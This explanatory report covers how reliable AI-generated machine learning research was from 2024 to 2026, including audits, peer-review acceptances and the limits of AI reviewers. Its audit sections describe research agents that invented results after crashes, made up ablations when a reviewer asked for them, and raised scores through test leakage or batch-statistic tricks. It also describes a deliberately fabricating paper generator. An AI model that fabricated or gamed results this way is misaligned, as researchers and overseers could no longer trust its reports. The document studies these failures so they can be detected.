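# How reliable AI-generated machine learning research has been, 2024 to 2026

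## What AI research systems do and how their work is checked

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Research in the field is mostly experimental. A researcher thinks of a better way to train a model, changes some code, runs it and compares the result with the old way. Nearly all of this happens on a computer, which makes the field a natural place to try automating science. Since 2024, several groups have built AI scientist systems, which are software built around a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) that carries out the whole research process, from idea to written paper. Research agent is a broader term for any language model that plans and runs experiments using tools, whether or not it writes a paper.

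### One run of the AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released the AI Scientist in August 2024 with academics at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes one of the system's runs from beginning to end.

The user first gives the system a template, a small program that already trains a model. In this run, the program trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data. Commercial diffusion models make pictures, but this one made sets of points on a plane, in shapes such as a pair of moons and a dinosaur, so the experiments needed little computing power.

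The language model then proposed research ideas one after another and scored each out of 10 for interest, feasibility and novelty. In the sixth round, it proposed splitting the network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for fine detail, and letting the network learn how much weight to give each branch at each step of removing noise. It scored this idea 9 for interest, 8 for feasibility and 8 for novelty. The system then searched Semantic Scholar, an online index of papers, for close precedents and classified the idea as new.

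Aider, a coding assistant, then edited the template and ran up to five experiments in order. When a run crashed, Aider received the error message and could try again up to four times. After each experiment, the system wrote notes in the style of a lab journal and revised its plan. Once the experiments were finished, it edited a plotting script to draw the figures. It wrote the paper section by section from its notes, with instructions to use only real results, and searched Semantic Scholar again for references. A language model reviewed the eleven-page paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, scored it 5 and recommended rejection. The average cost was under $15 per paper.

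Lu and colleagues checked the main results in the eleven-page paper against the logs and found that every number matched, down to the rounding. But the system had also written that the experiments ran on V100 graphics processors, when they ran on H100s and it had no way of knowing which were used. It described a change in score from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower scores are better. The code also had a subtle bug. The branch for fine detail was supposed to work on an enlarged version of the input, but the program used only two of the four enlarged dimensions, so in effect it enlarged nothing. The reviewing program asked for more detail about that step but did not identify the fault.

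The second version, which Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) described in *The AI Scientist-v2*, writes its code from scratch, without the template. It works in four stages: building a basic prototype, tuning settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributed. Within each stage it builds a tree of experiments, running several variants in parallel. Variants that crash, or whose plots a vision model flags as unreadable, go back for debugging. A language model picks the most promising of the rest to extend, and the best experiment from each stage is the starting point for the next. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, a *Nature* paper covering both versions, that a complete run takes from several hours to more than fifteen. One paper generated by this version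 passed peer review at a conference workshop.

The second version also repeats its chosen experiments with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices made in training a neural network, such as the starting values of its weights and the order of the training data. The same code gives slightly different results with different seeds, so a single run isn't enough to tell whether a small improvement is real.

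### Agents that chase a score

Yamada and colleagues took the idea of tree search from AIDE, an agent with the much narrower task of machine learning engineering. AIDE gives each version of a program a single score, such as its accuracy, and uses the scores to decide which version to refine or repair. It does not choose a research question or write a paper.

A lot of work on research agents uses metric-scored tasks, in which a program computes a number that measures success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples, including Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model to improve one fixed measure. In PostTrainBench, as *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) describes it, an agent has ten hours on one graphics processor to raise a small model's score on a given test.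 An open-ended task has no such number, and the agent must decide what evidence would answer the question. One example, from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

A model's score is meaningful only if three sets of data are kept separate: training data, which the model learns from; validation data, which the researcher uses to compare versions; and test data, which the researcher uses to measure the final version. Test data are called held-out when the researcher, human or AI, can't use them at all during development. Some benchmarks enforce part of this separation with software. In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), the scoring program returns a single number and never reveals the individual answers. An agent that can submit many times may still end up fitting the quirks of one test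 set. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a case of tuning to the data at hand, in which coding agents' gains on one year's data shrank by two thirds on data from a later year.

Small tests can also give misleading results. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions is roughly √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), which for accuracies near one half is about 0.07 with 50 questions and 0.02 with 541. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an agent whose base model scored 0.473 on a full test of 541 items. A retrained version appeared to reach 0.52 on a sample of 50, but the gain disappeared when the agent switched to the full test. Other agents have been less careful. *Open-Endedness Bench* reports on runs of the nanoGPT speedrun, where the aim is to train a small language model faster than the existing record. Only 16% of the results that agents read as improvements truly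 beat the run's previous best, but the agents built later experiments on 91% of these supposed improvements.

### How a reported number can be wrong

In an imaginary paper, an agent reports that its new method for training an image classifier reaches 91.4% accuracy on test images, compared with 90.0% for the standard method. At least six things could be wrong with the 91.4% figure.

A reported result could be fabricated, meaning that no experiment produced it. The run may have crashed, for example, and the language model may have filled the gap in the table with a plausible value. The claim about V100 processors was a small fabrication of this kind, about equipment rather than results.

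The figure could also be in the agent's files as the result of something else, such as the accuracy on validation images or the accuracy of a larger model, which is called misattribution. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) describe a real case in *Beyond fabrication*. An agent reported a result of 0.1000, and that value occurred 24 times in its files, but the best match was a configuration setting. They also warn that a number missing from the files isn't proof of fabrication, since the agent may have computed it and never saved it.

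Even if 91.4% is the right number from the right run, the agent may still conclude that its method improves image classification in general after trying only one dataset and one seed. Drawing a conclusion stronger than the experiments support is called overclaiming.

Selective reporting is harder to spot, because each run can be faultless. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one and averages 90.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points across seeds. If the agent runs it forty times, the best run will on average be about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, or 91.4% (90.0 + 2.16 × 0.65). An agent that reports only that run will appear to have found an improvement, when the difference is due entirely to chance.

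Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Here the agent might have trained on the test answers or edited the scoring script. The scoring program does return 91.4%, but in either case that score is very weak evidence of how well the classifier recognises images.

Finally, a result can be wrong because of a plain error, such as the enlargement that did not enlarge anything. If a bug copies some test images into the training data, the measured accuracy will be too high, even though the agent ran the experiment it described and reported the result it got.

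These labels describe what went wrong, regardless of intent. They also overlap, since a selected result usually supports an overclaim too. In five of the six cases, the number 91.4 can appear in the logs, so finding it there would rule out only one case.

### How people check the work

Researchers have used five main kinds of check, and each has its own blind spots.

In blind peer review, experts read a paper without knowing who or what wrote it. They can judge whether the argument is coherent and the topic is worth a paper, but they are unlikely to notice that a table doesn't match the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS doesn't expect its reviewers to verify every line.

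A second approach compares the paper with the code, logs and result files that the agent leaves behind. This can expose fabricated and misattributed numbers, as well as runs omitted from the paper if the agent kept their records. It can't establish that a correctly reported experiment was worth doing. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) argue that journals should require these records, because many faults lie in decisions made during the research that aren't visible in the finished paper.

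Luo and colleagues also ran controlled experiments, in which the investigator designs a task to expose a particular fault. In one, they randomly flipped a fifth of the test labels. A system that had learned the true rule perfectly should then score about 80%, so a score well above that would suggest it had access to the test labels. Such experiments can isolate a cause, which the other checks rarely do. However, they only test for faults the investigator anticipated, and the task may not resemble ordinary research.

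Automatic scoring takes few resources and is repeatable, but it measures only whether the score went up. It doesn't show how the system raised the score or assess anything about the research that the metric leaves out.

Grading by experts is the most thorough check. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. People who have spent months on a question can tell whether the evidence answers it. Expert grading is also expensive, which is why the study covered only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had done the work.

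Many studies leave some of the checking to an LLM judge, a language model that grades or reviews another system's output. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite earlier findings that such judges are sensitive to the order in which they see outputs and can prefer text they generated themselves. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 AI-written papers with a different model and software setup, the second judge passed twice as many as the first.

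Lu and colleagues report in *Nature* that the AI Scientist's own reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 66% on 2025 conference papers, the same as for human reviewers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good papers a reviewer accepts and the share of bad papers it rejects, with the conference's decisions as the standard. The matching figures can mislead because the program and the humans tended to make opposite errors. The program wrongly accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected and wrongly rejected 17% of those it had accepted. For humans, those rates were 17% and 52%, measured by having two committees judge the same submissions to an earlier conference. This leniency makes the program poor at catching bad papers, and the *Nature* paper's chart of AI Scientist papers improving with each newer model relies on the program's scores.

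### Reading a failure rate

Each failure rate in this literature is specific to the model tested. Given the same diffusion template and 51 ideas, the first AI Scientist completed 38 papers when it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 16 when it ran on GPT-4o, which had trouble with the typesetting. Both models are now more than two years old. Recent models differ just as widely. On the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*, 11 of the best model's 15 papers passed, while six of the nine models had no papers that passed. Even an accurate rate from 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to a system running in late 2026.

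Interpreting a reported success also requires knowing how many attempts were discarded. For the second AI Scientist's workshop submissions, the system generated about forty ideas, of which Yamada and colleagues picked three. They ran each several times from different seeds and chose the best manuscript for each. They disclose this selection and explain that they wanted to know whether the system could get at least one paper through review, not how often it would. If a system produces an acceptable paper 5% of the time, the chance of at least one acceptable paper in twenty tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer could submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. Selection also affects measured failure rates, since hand-picked papers will usually contain fewer errors than the system's unfiltered output.

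Comparing systems also requires repeated runs. Telling apart two coding agents that used the same model would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each on the single task in *Identical Runs, Different Results*.

### Alignment findings

An alignment finding is a research result about whether an AI system behaves as its developers and users intend, or about how to make it do so. An example would be evidence that a certain test catches models that conceal what they know. The main argument for delegating such work to AI is speed. Kirgis and colleagues note that leading companies already treat AI-run AI research as a goal, and that OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that one of its models had helped train a smaller one and saved its researchers several weeks. If AI speeds up the building of new models while people still study their behaviour at human pace, that study will fall behind. Giving some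 of it to the same AI systems is the obvious response, but a mistaken finding that a model is safe could lead a company to release it.

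## What acceptance by peer reviewers shows

The best-known evidence that AI systems can do research is that a few of their papers have passed peer review. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences. Several reviewers score each submission, and a more senior researcher weighs their reviews in a meta-review before the conference accepts or rejects the paper. The same conferences host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme where people present early work and most submissions are accepted.

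### The AI Scientist at a workshop

In 2025, the team that built the second AI Scientist submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop at ICLR, one of the three leading machine learning conferences. The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, invites reports of ideas that seemed promising but didn't work. Its organizers and the leaders of ICLR had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers.

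People selected heavily among the system's ideas, experiments and drafts, but did not edit the three papers. The supplement to Lu and colleagues' *Nature* paper gives larger counts than the team's first report did. The system proposed 25 ideas in core machine learning, of which the team kept two, and 136 in applied fields, of which it kept one that suited an available dataset on crop pests. The three ideas went through 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups. For the paper that eventually passed, the team kept one of 8 attempts and one of 24 write-ups. It dropped attempts whose code failed or whose experiment didn't match the hypothesis, and then drafts with broken citations, missing figures or the wrong length. Lu and colleagues correctly point out that the same three papers would have existed without this filtering, among many worse ones. But because of the filtering, reviewers saw the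 system's best work, as picked by people who could read its code.

The successful paper was about compositional generalization, a network's ability to handle new combinations of parts that appeared in its training data. The AI Scientist added a training penalty for large changes in the network's internal representation from one symbol to the next. The penalty didn't help on artificial arithmetic expressions, and it sometimes made training worse. The paper reported this negative result, which suited the workshop's theme. Reviewers gave it 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33, which placed it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

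The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any paper that was accepted, because researchers had not yet settled whether to publish AI-written work alongside human work. The paper therefore never went through a meta-review. Sakana AI concedes in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organizers could in theory still have rejected it, though they told the team they would very likely have accepted it.

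According to Lu and colleagues, the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% for the main ICLR conference that year. At that rate, three ordinary submissions would average about two acceptances and have a 97% chance of at least one (1 − 0.3³). The system's one acceptance in three is a little worse than that average, although three ordinary submissions would also get one acceptance or none about 22% of the time. The experiment showed that the system could write a paper that passes review at this level, but three submissions are too few to show much about how it compares with the workshop's human authors.

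### What the reviewers missed

Yamada and colleagues also reviewed the accepted paper and its code, and found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test sets. This is a serious flaw in a paper about new combinations, because a network can get a repeated expression right by memorizing it. The overlap also weakens the negative result, because a penalty that helped only with unseen expressions would have improved the test results less.

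They found several smaller faults. One caption described a plot of the validation loss incorrectly. Another figure contradicted the text by showing that a model with an attention mechanism clearly outperformed the plain version. The attention model's reported accuracy of 100% was mostly due to the task being easy, and it fell significantly when the team made the task harder. The paper also cited a 2016 textbook as the source of the LSTM, the type of network it used, instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 paper.

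The team also thought that the paper's description of its main idea could mislead readers. The penalty acted on the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol as it enters the network, but a reader could easily think that it acted on the hidden states, the network's running memory of the input so far. One of the two reviewers whose reviews Yamada and colleagues had permission to publish made this mistake in the review's summary and gave the paper its 7. The other gave it a 6 with a confidence rating of 2, which on the workshop's form means that the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. The expert graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, had written papers on the questions they graded.

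In Yamada and colleagues' summary, the three reviewers asked for a clearer motivation, tests on other kinds of network and a wider range of tasks. These requests were sensible, but meeting all of them would not have required removing the overlap. The team judged the paper a borderline accept for the workshop and thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

Human reviewers judge the manuscript and don't rerun the code, so it isn't surprising that they fail to notice a data overlap. But they also miss errors they could find with a web search. During final checks on papers already accepted for its 2026 conference, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found more than 100 that cited nonexistent literature. Software flagged the suspicious references, and senior members of the program committee confirmed them by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito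 and Watanabe, 2026) reports about 300 papers with invented references across ACL's conferences. Half of these were at EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing, which accepted more than 100 of them.

Language models are known to invent references, but ACL did not try to establish whether a person or a model had written each false one. Its reviewers caught many other invented references, and the organizers rejected those submissions outright. But a citation is probably the easiest factual claim in a paper to check. If more than 100 papers with false citations can get through review at a leading conference, a false number in a results table has a good chance of getting through too, since checking it could mean repeating the experiment.

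### Acceptances at main conferences

Intology, the company behind an AI research system called Zochi, announced in 2025 that the ACL conference had accepted a Zochi paper for its main proceedings. *zochi publishes a paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the announcement. ACL's main proceedings are much more selective than a workshop. The conference had accepted 21.3% of submissions the year before, and Intology said the paper's meta-review score of 4 put it in the top 8.2%. The paper was about jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to produce what its safety training is supposed to prevent.

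Intology described Zochi as the first AI system to pass review at such a conference independently. The company said that people had given Zochi only a general research area, and that the system had chosen the direction, written the code, run the experiments and drafted the text. According to the same announcement, people made the figures, formatted the citations and corrected minor writing errors. They also held several rounds of internal review, verified all the results and code before submission, and wrote the rebuttal to the reviewers' criticisms without using the system.

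ACL's reviewers judged a paper that people had checked and defended. That changes what the acceptance is evidence of, though it doesn't take away from the idea if Zochi found it as described. Verifying results and code is the step that would catch a 57% overlap between training and test data, and Intology doesn't say how much its staff had to correct beyond small errors of writing and formatting. A rebuttal can also matter, because it lets authors answer objections before the decision. Intology says it submitted only this paper, which it thought good enough to publish, and an earlier version had already been reviewed at an ICLR workshop.

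Another company, AutoScience, had papers by its system Carl accepted at ICLR 2025 in a track for very short papers. Lu and colleagues note that people wrote the related-work sections and edited other parts, and that the reviewers' average recommendation was to reject. The track aims to be inclusive and accepted the papers despite this recommendation.

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a later acceptance more modestly. It reports that ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted a paper for a talk in its main program. The researchers had used a development version of their system to automate parts of a project on training neural networks without the standard method, backpropagation. They verified the work thoroughly, edited the manuscript and submitted only that paper. They describe the paper as the work of human researchers using a tool and take responsibility for its claims.

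The AI Scientist's paper went unedited to reviewers at a workshop that accepted most submissions. The Zochi and ALIFE papers passed peer review at main conferences after people had checked and corrected them. These results don't show how often an unedited paper would pass at a main conference, and none of the three teams set out to measure that.

### How much depends on luck

Peer review is also inconsistent. NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and again in 2021 by having two committees judge the same papers. In 2021, the organizers duplicated roughly a tenth of submissions and sent each copy to a separate set of reviewers and chairs, who didn't know about the duplication. Leaving out withdrawn papers, Lu and colleagues give these counts:

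| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 462 |

The committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 27%. If they had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 39%, so their decisions depended at least partly on the papers themselves. But they agreed mostly on which papers to reject. The second committee rejected more than half of the 206 papers that the first accepted.

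This matters for AI-written papers because a developer can produce many of them. If each of *n* independent submissions has a chance *p* of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In the table, the second committee accepted 96 of the 558 papers that the first rejected, so *p* is roughly 0.17 for a paper that doesn't deserve a place. At that rate, a developer needs four submissions for a better than even chance of an acceptance (53%) and thirteen for a chance above 90%.

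That estimate overstates a weak paper's chances, since many NeurIPS rejections are competent work that narrowly missed acceptance. If a really poor paper has only a 2% chance, the developer needs 35 submissions for an even chance of at least one acceptance and 114 for a 90% chance. At the first AI Scientist's cost of under $15 a paper, 114 papers would cost less than about $1,700, and the main burden would fall on the reviewers.

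The same counts give a rough estimate of how much one acceptance should raise a reader's confidence in a paper. If a good paper is one the first committee accepted, then the second committee accepted 48% of the good papers and 17% of the rest, so an acceptance was 2.8 times as likely for a good paper. A reader who gave a system's paper a 10% chance of being good should raise that to about 24% after learning that it was accepted. The true ratio is probably somewhat higher, because the first committee made mistakes too.

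Suppose that the developer submitted thirteen papers of similar quality and announced only that one was accepted. If all thirteen were good, at least one would almost certainly be accepted, but if all were weak, the chance would still be 91%. The ratio falls to about 1.1, and the reader's estimate should rise only from 10% to 11%. An announced acceptance therefore means little unless the developer also reports the number of submissions, as Yamada and colleagues and Intology both did.

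### AI systems as reviewers

Large conferences need a lot of reviewing. In 2025, NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers for 21,575 valid submissions, each of which needed several reviews.

One response is to have AI systems review papers as well. Stanford University and the company Together AI held the first Agents4Science conference in 2025, where AI systems were the main authors and the reviewers, though human researchers could contribute to the papers. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which describes a system whose developers submitted a paper there, says the reviewers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The organizers had given these models sample reviews from the two most recent ICLR conferences as a guide.

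Most claims that AI reviewers can match human reviewers are based on how well the AI predicts human decisions. The Automated Reviewer, the program that scores the AI Scientist's papers, has a language model write five separate reviews and then combine them in a meta-review. Its balanced accuracy in predicting ICLR decisions was 69% for papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% for papers from 2025, compared with 66% for human reviewers. The three-point difference on the older papers was not statistically significant, and the model's training data may have included some of those decisions.

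The human figure comes from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment and the program's from ICLR, so they are based on different papers submitted to different conferences. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that no better comparison exists. The program compares less well with humans on plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that match. On the older papers it scored 65%, the same as a rule that rejects everything, while the human committees scored 73%.

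The program's strictness also depends heavily on its setup. In one of the team's tests, it wrongly accepted 45% of rejected papers. Adding an instruction to reject when uncertain cut that to 18% but raised wrongful rejections from 15% to 41%. Replacing the underlying model, o4-mini, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised wrongful acceptances to 74%, while replacing it with GPT-4o lowered them to 3%. The program at first rated all three workshop submissions below the acceptance threshold. After the team adjusted the program's instructions to suit a workshop, it passed the one that human reviewers had liked.

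This affects how to read the *Nature* paper's chart, which shows AI Scientist papers improving with newer models. The models' release dates account for about half of the variation in the program's scores (R² = 0.517), and each point on the chart averages three or six papers. Papers from the newest models tested, released in 2025, scored close to the borderline for workshop acceptance. Scores also rose when the system could run more experiments for each paper.

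Being equally lenient with every paper would not cause the reviewing program to score papers by newer models higher. Human judgment also gives the trend some support. When the team read papers by the first AI Scientist, it ranked those written with Claude Sonnet 3.5 above those written with GPT-4o, as the program did. But newer models also write more polished prose. If the program rewards polish, its scores would rise even if the experiments were no better.

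In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested how well a paper can do in review on presentation alone. They built a program that writes machine learning papers with entirely invented results and runs no experiments. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers. The team used 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions to set two pass marks. The stricter mark was the score at which the AI reviewers would accept about the same share of real papers as the conference did, roughly 32%. The looser mark was the score at which a real paper had at least an even chance of acceptance by people.

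The most successful type of fabricated paper passed 67.0% of the time at the stricter mark and 82.0% at the looser one. The abstract by Jiang and colleagues on the ACL 2026 proceedings page gives the top rate as 18%, but the full text they posted online gives 82.0% in both the abstract and the table of results. The top rate can't be 18%, because the lowest acceptance rate in the table is 32.0%. The error may have come from subtracting 82% from 100%.

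At least one of the three AI reviewers raised a concern about integrity for 31% to 52% of papers, depending on the type of paper. But these concerns often had little effect on the score. One reviewer, o4-mini, raised them for only 2% to 8% of papers, and when it did, it still gave a passing score at least half the time. The Automated Reviewer also runs on o4-mini, but with different instructions and five reviews per paper.

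Telling the models to look for fabrication did not solve the problem. On a mixed set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, this instruction raised the share that drew a concern from 57% to 86%, but it also raised the share that passed the stricter mark from 28% to 44%. The most accurate model at telling real papers from fabricated ones was o3, at 67%, where guessing would give 50%. When detection was its only task, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones.

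The experiment shows that these AI reviewers could give high scores to papers with no research behind them, so a high score from a similar reviewer is poor evidence that an AI scientist system did good research. The results are for 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. The reviewers could not run code or search the literature, and no people reviewed the papers. Jiang and colleagues built their program to deceive, so the acceptance rates don't measure how often ordinary research agents invent results.

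AI reviewers also have trouble with honest mistakes. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) tested several automatic reviewing methods on papers whose results, interpretations and claims don't fit together, and found that these flaws had no significant effect on the reviews. Such flaws can be spotted from the paper's text alone. To catch faults in the experiments themselves, Lu and colleagues suggest giving the Automated Reviewer the experiment logs as well as the finished paper. Human auditors of AI scientist systems have already worked from such records.

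## Audits of the systems of 2024 and 2025

### Wrong numbers in the first AI Scientist's papers

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) carried out the first thorough outside audit of Sakana AI's original system in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They ran the system on GPT-4o and examined the papers it wrote and the code and results behind them. Baumgart, then a third-year computer science student, set up the system and ran the experiments.

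The team wrote a template that trains a simple film recommender on MovieLens-100k, a public set of 100,000 ratings, and asked the system for ways to reduce its energy use. The team supplied two ideas and the system proposed ten more. The system classified all twelve as new, although at least four were already known, including training on small batches of data, which is standard practice.

Five of the twelve experiments failed because the system couldn't fix errors in its own code. The other seven each led to a paper, at an average cost of $6 in model fees. Beel and colleagues found incorrect or invented numbers in four of the seven. They don't say how many of these numbers the system made up and how many it copied wrongly, so the four papers can't all be counted as cases of fabrication.

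An experiment could run and still mislead, as with one of the team's own ideas, e-fold cross-validation. Researchers often test a model by k-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into *k* parts, trains the model *k* times, leaving out a different part for testing each time, and averages the *k* scores. E-fold cross-validation replaces the fixed *k* with a number *e*, chosen to be just large enough for a reliable estimate. It saves energy because the model trains fewer times, but at best it performs about as well as k-fold cross-validation.

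The AI Scientist planned to try *e* = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code left *e* at 2 throughout and never reran the k-fold baseline. The results still made e-fold look better than k-fold, which Beel and colleagues call impossible by design. The system added 818 characters to the program in its first round of editing, and the program's length didn't change in the other four. The paper didn't cite earlier work on e-fold cross-validation, even though that work uses the same name and is indexed in Semantic Scholar, which the system searches.

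Another paper presented a method as energy-efficient because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115. Memory use had risen, and the paper didn't discuss whether a one-second difference was meaningful.

The AI Scientist's own reviewing program recommended rejecting all seven papers. It often criticized them for using a single small dataset, which the human team had chosen. It did not flag the faulty experiments, missing sections or repeated text. Its rejections are weak evidence of poor quality, because it also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted.

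This audit covered one template, one dataset and one model. Papoyan repeated it with the same dataset and model in *AI Scientist in Practice*, a student project at the same university. Three of eight experiments failed, and the system marked four of five known ideas as new. The failure rate seems fairly stable in this setup, but neither study shows how the system would perform in others.

### Inventing results when the real ones are missing

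Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report in *MLR-Bench* that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases. The benchmark has 201 research tasks based on the themes of machine learning workshops, but the 80% comes from only ten tasks, which the team picked by hand and which were mostly about trustworthy AI. Language models wrote ideas and proposals for all 201 tasks, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran experiments for the ten using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to an LLM judge that could see the code and logs, the reported results in eight of the ten came from synthetic or placeholder data.

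This agent invented data in eight of the ten tasks, which shows that it often did so but doesn't give a precise rate. Even if the tasks had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 44% to 97%.

Judging by the logs, the agent typically fabricated results after a program crashed or it couldn't install software that the experiment needed. Instead of stopping or reporting the failure, it wrote code that generated plausible numbers and presented these as findings. It had been explicitly instructed not to use synthetic results or fake data, but also to keep debugging until the script ran without errors, run every baseline method and make sure that no figure was empty. The instructions didn't cover cases where an experiment couldn't be run at all. Chen and colleagues suspect from the logs that the agent had learned to put complete-looking output ahead of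 correct output, but they didn't test this by varying the instructions.

Ten researchers who had reviewed for major conferences also read AI-written papers from the benchmark. They caught some of the invented results because the values were implausible. In one paper, random sampling scored 0.65 where it should have scored about 0.5. The LLM judge found more cases because it could inspect the code.

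But LLM judges also disagreed about which system's papers were sounder. The MLR-Agent team had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate the soundness of ten papers by the second AI Scientist and ten by its own system, which uses Claude Code for its experiments. Gemini gave the AI Scientist papers an average of 5.0 out of 10 and the MLR-Agent papers 2.0, while Claude gave them 2.4 and 5.6.

In a separate count, the two judges listed suspected faults in both systems' papers, and human annotators checked the evidence for each one and confirmed or dismissed it. More than half of each system's papers contained faked results, and more than half described methods that the code didn't implement. Almost all of the AI Scientist's papers had both faults. The AI Scientist ran on o4-mini here and had one attempt at each task, so nobody had filtered its output as Yamada and colleagues did before submitting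 to the workshop. The annotators checked only the faults that a judge had raised, so they may have missed others.

Reviewer feedback can also lead a system to fabricate experiments. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* describes a system from the University of Tokyo that starts from a published paper and its code, looks for an improvement and writes a new paper about it. An AI reviewer comments on each draft. When the reviewer asked for more thorough ablations, the writing program often made some up, and the review score rose. Telling the program not to invent data wasn't enough, so the developers also gave it a structured summary of the real results, with a detailed description of each experiment. It still sometimes described work that nobody had done.

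In both projects, the agent was expected to supply a result it didn't have, and an instruction not to fabricate one didn't reliably stop it. The Tokyo team's experience suggests that developers can reduce fabrication by making real results easy for the writing program to find.

The Tokyo team also checked three of its system's unedited papers against the code and results. Claude Sonnet 4 had written the code and the text. The team found no citations to nonexistent papers and no methods that leaked test data. But at least two papers described auxiliary experiments that were never run, and at least two drew conclusions that their figures didn't support. One described a step that was optional in the code and wasn't used in the experiments. Newly added citations were often irrelevant, probably because the system had read only the abstracts.

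The invented experiments were in the ablations and analysis, so a reader who checked only the main results would have missed them.

The developers were well placed to find such faults because some of them had written two of the three papers that the system was given to improve. But they had generated 18 papers and chosen the best for each starting paper after looking at the text, results and code. For one starting paper, DeepReviewer, an AI reviewer, had given the chosen paper a score of 6 and others 6.25 and 6.5. The developers read these higher-scoring papers and found more invented numbers and claims in them.

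The developers also saw false improvements during development that didn't reach the three chosen papers. One task was to detect images that belong to none of the known classes. The test program loaded images from known and unknown classes in separate batches. The agent often adjusted each image's score using statistics from its batch, which carried information about the right answer because every image in a batch was of the same type. This raised the measured performance without improving the method. The developers say a human expert would recognize this mistake immediately, but they expect it to persist even as coding agents improve.

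### What reviewers can tell from the manuscript

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems on the same eight assignments, each based on a paper that had won an award at ICML 2025, another leading machine learning conference. The systems mostly ran on GPT-4o and o3-mini, models from 2024 and early 2025. The 48 attempts produced 45 manuscripts. Of these, 37 were long enough to review, and automated reviewers accepted ten.

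Three people with research experience in machine learning then read each of the ten papers, knowing that an AI system had written it. They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. The rate by system was 100% for AI Researcher, 67% for Tiny Scientist, 59% for Agent Laboratory and 33% for CycleResearcher. The automated reviewers accepted no papers from either version of the AI Scientist, so these figures exclude both.

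This ranking is a poor guide to which system fabricates least. AI Researcher's rate comes from one paper, in which reviewers found unfilled placeholders such as "[Dataset Name]". CycleResearcher has the lowest rate, but it doesn't run experiments. A language model writes its entire paper, so any experimental results it reports must be invented. The human reviewers judged only the manuscripts, and Gaddipati and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't validate the experiments. CycleResearcher's text was also more fluent, which may have made its fabrications harder to notice.

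The same problem also affects the study's conclusion that spending more on computation doesn't lead to better papers. CycleResearcher was the cheapest system, at 46 cents a paper, partly because it skipped the experiments. It did slightly better with human reviewers than the others, while AI Researcher, which cost a median of $17.72, did worst.

### Checking every number against the code

*MLR-Bench*'s first author, Hui Chen, also led a larger audit, *FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). *FabScore* used a coding agent to check individual results in 144 AI-written papers that came with code.

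The agent extracts every numerical result from a paper's tables and results section, plus the labels of its figures, and treats each as a separate claim. It then reads the code and any saved logs. If these clearly confirm or contradict a claim, it gives a verdict. Otherwise, it runs the relevant experiment and compares the output with the paper.

The agent gives each claim one of six verdicts. "Verified" means that the code or a new run supports the claim. Two verdicts cover claims that the agent couldn't check, either because it found no relevant code or because the code wasn't enough to decide. The other three are types of fabrication. In data fabrication, the code uses different data from what the paper names. In experiment fabrication, the code carries out a different procedure. In result fabrication, the reported number doesn't match the output. If a claim has several of these faults,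 the agent records only the first that applies, in the order data, experiment, result.

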